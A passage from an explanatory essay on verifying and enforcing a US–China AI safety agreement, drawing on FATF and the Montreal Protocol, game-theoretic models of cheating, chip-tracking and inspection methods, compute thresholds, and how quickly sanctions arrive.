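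Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries passed the required laws on terrorist financing faster than comparable countries, partly because of market pressure. In Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, courts also convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, and Sajid Mir, who Pakistani officials had earlier said was dead. Those convictions were politically difficult, which is evidence against the idea that countries only did what was easy.

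Pressure from blacklists seems to have changed behaviour where states applied it, but they applied it mostly to weak countries. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies, which the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) forbid. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under this pressure for years, followed the rule better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on company ownership, but FATF did not add it to its lists. Congress passed a law to close the gap in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

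An AI agreement could copy FATF's peer visits and public list, and insurers or foreign customers might well avoid a listed company. A bank that breaks FATF's standards looks like a liability to investors, but they might be drawn to a laboratory that inspectors caught training a model above the limit, because it would probably have the best model on the market. A government project would not need investors.

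### What the regimes that held had in common

Countries complied best with the Montreal Protocol. The Financial Action Task Force's lists changed laws in many countries and behaviour in some. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complied, but it failed to stop a few determined ones from pursuing nuclear weapons. Countries complied with the Kyoto Protocol only where it required little of them. The Montreal Protocol probably worked better partly because its members agreed on what to measure, which was tonnes of listed chemicals. When they voted for a faster phase-out, the change also bound every member six months later without a new ratification.

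Computing power is a possible equivalent for AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed AI treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and found that most would regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them, because computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But the proposed limits differ by a factor of 10,000. Some researchers want to revise the limit as often as every couple of months, so even Montreal's procedure might be too slow. Tests of what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but Scholefield and colleagues describe them as immature and unable to certify that a system is safe.

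| Feature that helped | Where it existed | Would an AI safety agreement between the United States and China have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty costs the punishers little | Montreal, FATF | No. Chip companies would lose customers, and the target could retaliate |
| The offender can't block or escape the penalty | Montreal; FATF, except for the strongest states | Not by default. Either power could veto a finding or leave |
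| An acceptable substitute exists for what the rule forbids | Montreal; the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for countries with a nuclear ally | No. A less capable system doesn't replace a more capable one |
| Members receive something for complying | Montreal's fund, FATF's access to banks | Possibly, if it restored trade in chips |
| Others can measure a breach | Montreal; the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where inspectors have access | Partly. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge what a model can do |

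## Can an AI violation be caught and punished in time?

Inspectors also have to measure a breach quickly. Factories in eastern China released a banned CFC for several years, which slightly slowed the ozone layer's recovery, but the authorities could still shut the factories afterwards. A secret AI project that ran for several years might give its owner a decisive lead. The condition *p* × *L* > *G* leaves out timing, so it counts a late penalty the same as an early one.

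### When cheating might end the game

Suppose that the four-state example repeats, and that a cheat might gain a decisive lead before the others stop contributing. Restraint is the better choice only if

$$\frac{R}{1-d} \ge T + hW + (1-h)\frac{dP}{1-d}$$

*R* is what a state earns each round while everybody cooperates (32 points in the example), *T* is what it earns in the round when it cheats alone (44), and *P* is what it earns each round once cooperation has collapsed (20). A state values the next round *d* times as much as this one. If *d* is 0.9, ten points next round are worth nine now, and 32 points in every round are worth 320 altogether. Cheating yields a decisive lead with probability *h*, and that lead is worth *W*.

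If *h* is zero, cheating is worth 224 points, much less than restraint. Restraint fails once *W* exceeds 660 if *h* is 0.2, or 372 if *h* is 0.5. Cooperation from the next round onwards is worth 288 points to a state, so at even odds, a lead worth only about 30 per cent more than continued cooperation is enough to make cheating the better choice.

A separate penalty has a limited effect because a state that wins a decisive lead can ignore it. The table shows how large *W* can be before restraint fails, with and without a penalty of 100 points.

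| Chance of a decisive lead (*h*) | No penalty | Penalty falls only if the cheat fails to gain the lead | Penalty falls in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,140 | 2,040 | 2,140 |
| 0.2 | 660 | 1,060 | 1,160 |
| 0.5 | 372 | 472 | 572 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 325 | 425 |

A late penalty does little to deter cheating that will probably succeed. A state could be penalized whether or not its cheating succeeded if, for example, it had left a deposit with a neutral country and forfeited it as soon as inspectors found the breach.

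*W* is smaller if the winner might lose control of its own AI. Suppose a lead is worth 1,000 points to a state that keeps control, and losing control would do it 2,000 points of damage. With the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues assumed, the lead is worth 0.85 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 2,000, or 550 points. A state with a 0.2 chance of gaining the lead would then hold back. If it put the risk at 1 per cent, the lead would be worth 970 points and it would cheat. Better safety techniques can therefore make cheating more tempting by reducing the risk of losing control.

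Verification lowers *h* as well as raising *p*. Suppose a secret project has a 3 per cent chance each month of reaching a decisive lead.

| Months before the others stop the project | *h* | Restraint fails once *W* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 1,279 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 755 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 494 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 365 |

Nobody knows the real chance that a violator would gain a decisive lead in a given month. It seems low for ordinary projects, since no lead in AI has been decisive so far and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. It would be much higher for a project in which AI systems had taken over the research.

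### A race with a prize at the end

The threat to stop cooperating has the same weakness in models of an AI race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers working towards a very large prize, who choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. Precautions take money and time, so a developer that skips them moves faster, but if it wins, an accident may wipe out everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

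Suppose that two developers are competing and that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of an accident is above 78 per cent, developers end up careful without any pressure. If it is below 33 per cent, recklessness is better even for the two developers combined, because the extra speed is worth more than what they lose to accidents. Between those levels, both would do better if both were careful, but recklessness spreads because a reckless developer finishes ahead of a careful one and takes the whole prize.

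In most repeated games, a player can keep a partner cooperating by copying its last move. Han and colleagues found that this strategy did not improve safety in their race model. When nearly all the reward comes at the end, a player loses very little if the other side stops cooperating in the remaining rounds.

They then let a careful developer punish a reckless one by slowing it down, which also slowed the punisher. In the real world this might mean reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. How well it worked depended on how much speed the punisher lost. Suppose the punishment cuts the reckless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The careful developer is then ahead. If the punishment takes 1 off both speeds, the punisher stops while its target continues at 0.5. A punishment heavy enough to stop both restored safety wherever the two had a shared interest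 in it.

Punishment that was effective and took little from the punisher also suppressed risk-taking in races where the danger was low and speed was good for everyone, so Han and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword". Rewards, such as sharing knowledge with a careful developer so that it moves faster, did not have this drawback.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers a way around this problem with a later version of the model. Before they start, two developers can pledge to take precautions. The pledge holds only if both make it, and only a developer that pledges and then skips precautions faces a sanction. In this version, developers mostly took precautions where these were in their shared interest and took risks where the danger was low. The results were similar whether the other developer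 or an outside institution imposed the sanction.

The pledge worked because developers that made it skipped precautions against rivals that refused, so refusing gave no head start. Punishing everyone who took risks, whether or not they had pledged, did worse. It either suppressed useful risk-taking or, when punishers lost a lot by punishing, left much of the dangerous risk-taking unchecked. The pledge still needed an effective penalty, because some developers pledged and then cheated when punishment was inefficient.

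The model supports asking treaty members to agree to a penalty before they are accused of anything. It gives much weaker support to leaving states outside the treaty unpunished, because in the model an accident ruins only the developer that took the risk, whereas an accident with a very powerful AI system could harm every country, including careful ones.

The model also assumes very fast enforcement. Each developer sees what the other did in one round and punishes any violation in the next. A race in the examples lasts about 100 rounds, so the delay is about 1 per cent of the race.

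### What inspectors could see

Inspectors can come closest to that speed in data centres they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four checks: that a state has described its AI work truthfully, that this work is within the rules, that its declared data centres aren't doing anything else, and that it has no hidden ones. A cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false descriptions but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat will hide a data centre and face a 30 per cent chance of discovery.

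Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this work, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Each chip's own record of what it ran | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs research, but some versions could be added to existing chips |
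| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that employees know | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Whether employees' accounts agree | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | In use already |

The technical layers could reveal a forbidden run while it was under way, but nobody can predict when a whistleblower will come forward. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5 per cent. However, some layers could fail together, because a government running a secret project could intimidate its staff and so weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. All six layers are designed to detect work that uses thousands of chips over several months,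 and would be less reliable for anything smaller.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each AI chip a second, tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or stop it from doing something forbidden. Rival countries would have to trust that nobody had secretly altered these processors in the factory, so inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examine one in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a cheat who slips in 1,000 altered devices. The chance is about 10 per cent for 100 devices and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. Sampling would therefore probably catch violations as large as frontier training requires, but it would probably miss small ones, such as the theft of a single powerful model.

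None of this hardware is ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected most methods to need years of research, though they thought one kind of add-on processor could be designed and tested in less than two years. They pointed out that human inspectors can often do the job instead, if governments let them in. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and watch the doors.

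AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes much further, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies with read-only access to internal messages, code and computing logs. These companies already log their experiments to keep track of their computers, so inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether AI systems were doing research by themselves. They might notice a forbidden project within days.

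One objection is that each country would be showing its rival everything. The article replies that secrets already leak through staff turnover, bribery and hacking, so inspection would change little. The leading company would find that hard to accept, because inspection would replace an uncertain leak with a complete one. The comparison with American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads doesn't settle the objection either, because counting a warhead doesn't teach anyone how to build it. Still, the proposal weakens the claim that an agreement must wait for new technology, though it would do little about a laboratory the inspectors didn't know existed.

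### How long a forbidden training run takes

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues limits AI training runs by their total number of calculations, or operations. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones need no permission. Outside monitored sites, nobody may assemble a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

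An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Developers rarely keep their chips fully busy, but if they achieve half that speed, sixteen chips perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²² total operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. The chips run twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, which gives the draft's own figures of 7.3 days and two years. Either way, a group small enough to escape monitoring would need years to complete a banned run.

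This protection weakens as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues note that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year.

| Years after the agreement starts | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run at the start | Time on 16 unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
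| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |

A few months after the fourth year, the same run would take fewer than 10²² operations, and a developer could do it legally without telling anyone.

The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the operations needed halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. After three years of such progress, a run that now takes four years would take between ten days and eight months. The pace may well have sped up since 2023, because AI systems now do part of the research. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, and another invention of that size would immediately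 shorten the four-year run to under seven months.

The draft tries to slow the trend by banning research into better training methods. It also lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. Either government could therefore prevent a lasting change to a threshold it was quietly benefiting from.

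A government with about $50 million to spend could cheat faster by setting up 100 groups of 16 chips. If it managed to split the work among them, it could finish a banned run in about two weeks. The draft treats chips that work together as a single group, so this would be a clear breach, but someone would still have to detect it.

### The enforcement breaking point

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a hidden site must be to escape detection. They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working. They expect inspectors to be able to monitor known data centres and track new chips even if the threshold falls a long way, since only a few companies can make the chips. The search for existing sites that were never declared fails first.

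A site with 10,000 H100-class chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for its building. A program that searches satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The table shows these findings and the time each site would need at half capacity. The last column uses 10²⁷ operations, the level at which two other treaty proposals would ban training.

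| Hidden H100-class chips | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container | 8 months | More than 600 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable from satellites | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 6 hours | 8 months |

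A limit near today's largest training runs is much easier to enforce than the MIRI limit. A site too small to find would need decades to perform 10²⁷ operations, and a site that could do so within a year would be very hard to hide. But if the computation needed to match a run of that size falls threefold a year, a project started two years from now could match it with 10,000 chips in under nine months.

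These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone were deliberately concealing it. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

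Insiders may expose a secret project even if its buildings go unnoticed. A large project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and if each of 200 insiders has an independent 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 50 insiders, it is about 40 per cent. As AI systems do more of the work, a secret project will need fewer people, so this source of warning will weaken too.

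### How quickly sanctions arrive

Nuclear inspectors already set their deadlines by how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for natural uranium, which needs much more processing. On the same principle, AI inspectors would visit a site with 100,000 chips far more often than one with 1,000.

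To punish a violation in time, governments must find it, decide on a penalty and make the penalty hurt before the cheat succeeds. Governments have varied widely in how quickly they decide.

| Event | Penalty | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear tests, May 1998 | American sanctions required by law | 2 days |
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | UN trade embargo | 4 days |
| European complaint about Iran, August 2025 | Return of UN sanctions | 1 month |
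| North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, January 2003 | Broad UN sanctions | 3 years and 9 months |
| Antigua's WTO complaint, 2003 | Final permission to retaliate | Nearly 10 years |

Suppose a hidden site with 10,000 chips starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes almost eight months, and intelligence agencies find it after four. The MIRI draft's complaint procedure would take about another week if no great power blocked it. If a decision on sanctions then came as quickly as the return of sanctions on Iran, the run would still have more than two months left. If it came as slowly as the response to North Korea, the run would have finished three years earlier, and the violator could have copied the trained system to other sites. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that a limit has to prevent anyone from training a dangerous system in the first place.

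Penalties also take time to work. Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out by force, almost seven months after the embargo began. Cutting off new chips would be just as slow to affect a training run, because the violator could continue with the chips it already had. The cut-off would threaten its next project, but that helps only if the current one doesn't bring a decisive lead. Shutting off computing power that the violator rents abroad would work within hours, but a government planning a violation would probably avoid renting any. Sabotage is also quick, but it carries the dangers already described.

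### Penalties that trigger themselves

Governments can save time by agreeing on the penalty beforehand and having it take effect unless they vote to stop it. The Iran nuclear deal did this by making the return of sanctions the default. An automatic penalty also makes forgiveness harder, which partly answers Barrett's objection that injured states will prefer not to punish.

The sanctions on India were automatic as well. A 1994 American law required the president to punish any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a bomb, and Bill Clinton did so two days after India's first test. Pakistan could see what penalty it would face, but it tested its own bombs before the end of the month. India had just shown its weapons, so no available penalty was likely to outweigh what Pakistan expected to gain from testing. In July, Congress exempted farm exports because American farmers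 were losing sales. The United States lifted most of the remaining sanctions in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The law had made the penalty fast and certain, but could not make it large enough to deter Pakistan or keep it in place.

The European Union had similar trouble with its limits on government deficits. In 2003 its finance ministers declined to move towards penalties against France and Germany. The Union then changed the rules so that a proposed fine would stand unless a large majority voted against it. But the European Commission could still choose what to propose, and in 2016 it proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had broken the limits.

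An automatic penalty therefore needs a trigger that officials can't argue away. A suspicious sensor reading would be a poor trigger. If monitoring gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of quarters, a state that never cheats has a 55 per cent chance of being punished at least once in ten years, and players in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment responded badly to being wrongly punished. Baker and colleagues suggest milder steps when the evidence is unclear, first a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, then a temporary pause of the computers in question.

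A refusal to cooperate is a much better trigger for penalties. Both sides can see whether a state admitted inspectors within the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows, or updated its list of chips within 90 days. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation in itself. A state with nothing to hide can avoid the penalty by letting inspectors in. But this works only if inspectors ask to see only what they need. Otherwise, a rival could demand entry to military sites and trigger the penalty when the state refused.

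The penalty could also be built into the chips. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they receive a new licence at regular intervals. A punished state would lose its computing power when its licences ran out, without anyone having to vote for an embargo. The length of the licence determines how much computing a cheat could do before then. Running at half capacity, 100,000 H100-class chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days and 3 × 10²⁵ in a week.

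Governments would worry, as they would about shut-off switches, that a rival might refuse to renew licences out of spite or during an unrelated crisis. Aarne and Petrie propose a design that partly addresses this worry. Chips enforce rules that the parties update by consensus. Updates expire, and if the parties can't agree on a new one, the chips fall back on a basic set of rules agreed at the start. A political dispute would then restrict what the computers could do without making them useless to ordinary users. The fallback would also protect the agreement if the basic rules already banned the most dangerous training.

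None of these measures covers undeclared chips that lack the special hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to declare and gather their chips. A government that planned to cheat would use that time, and the months of negotiation before it, to hide some.
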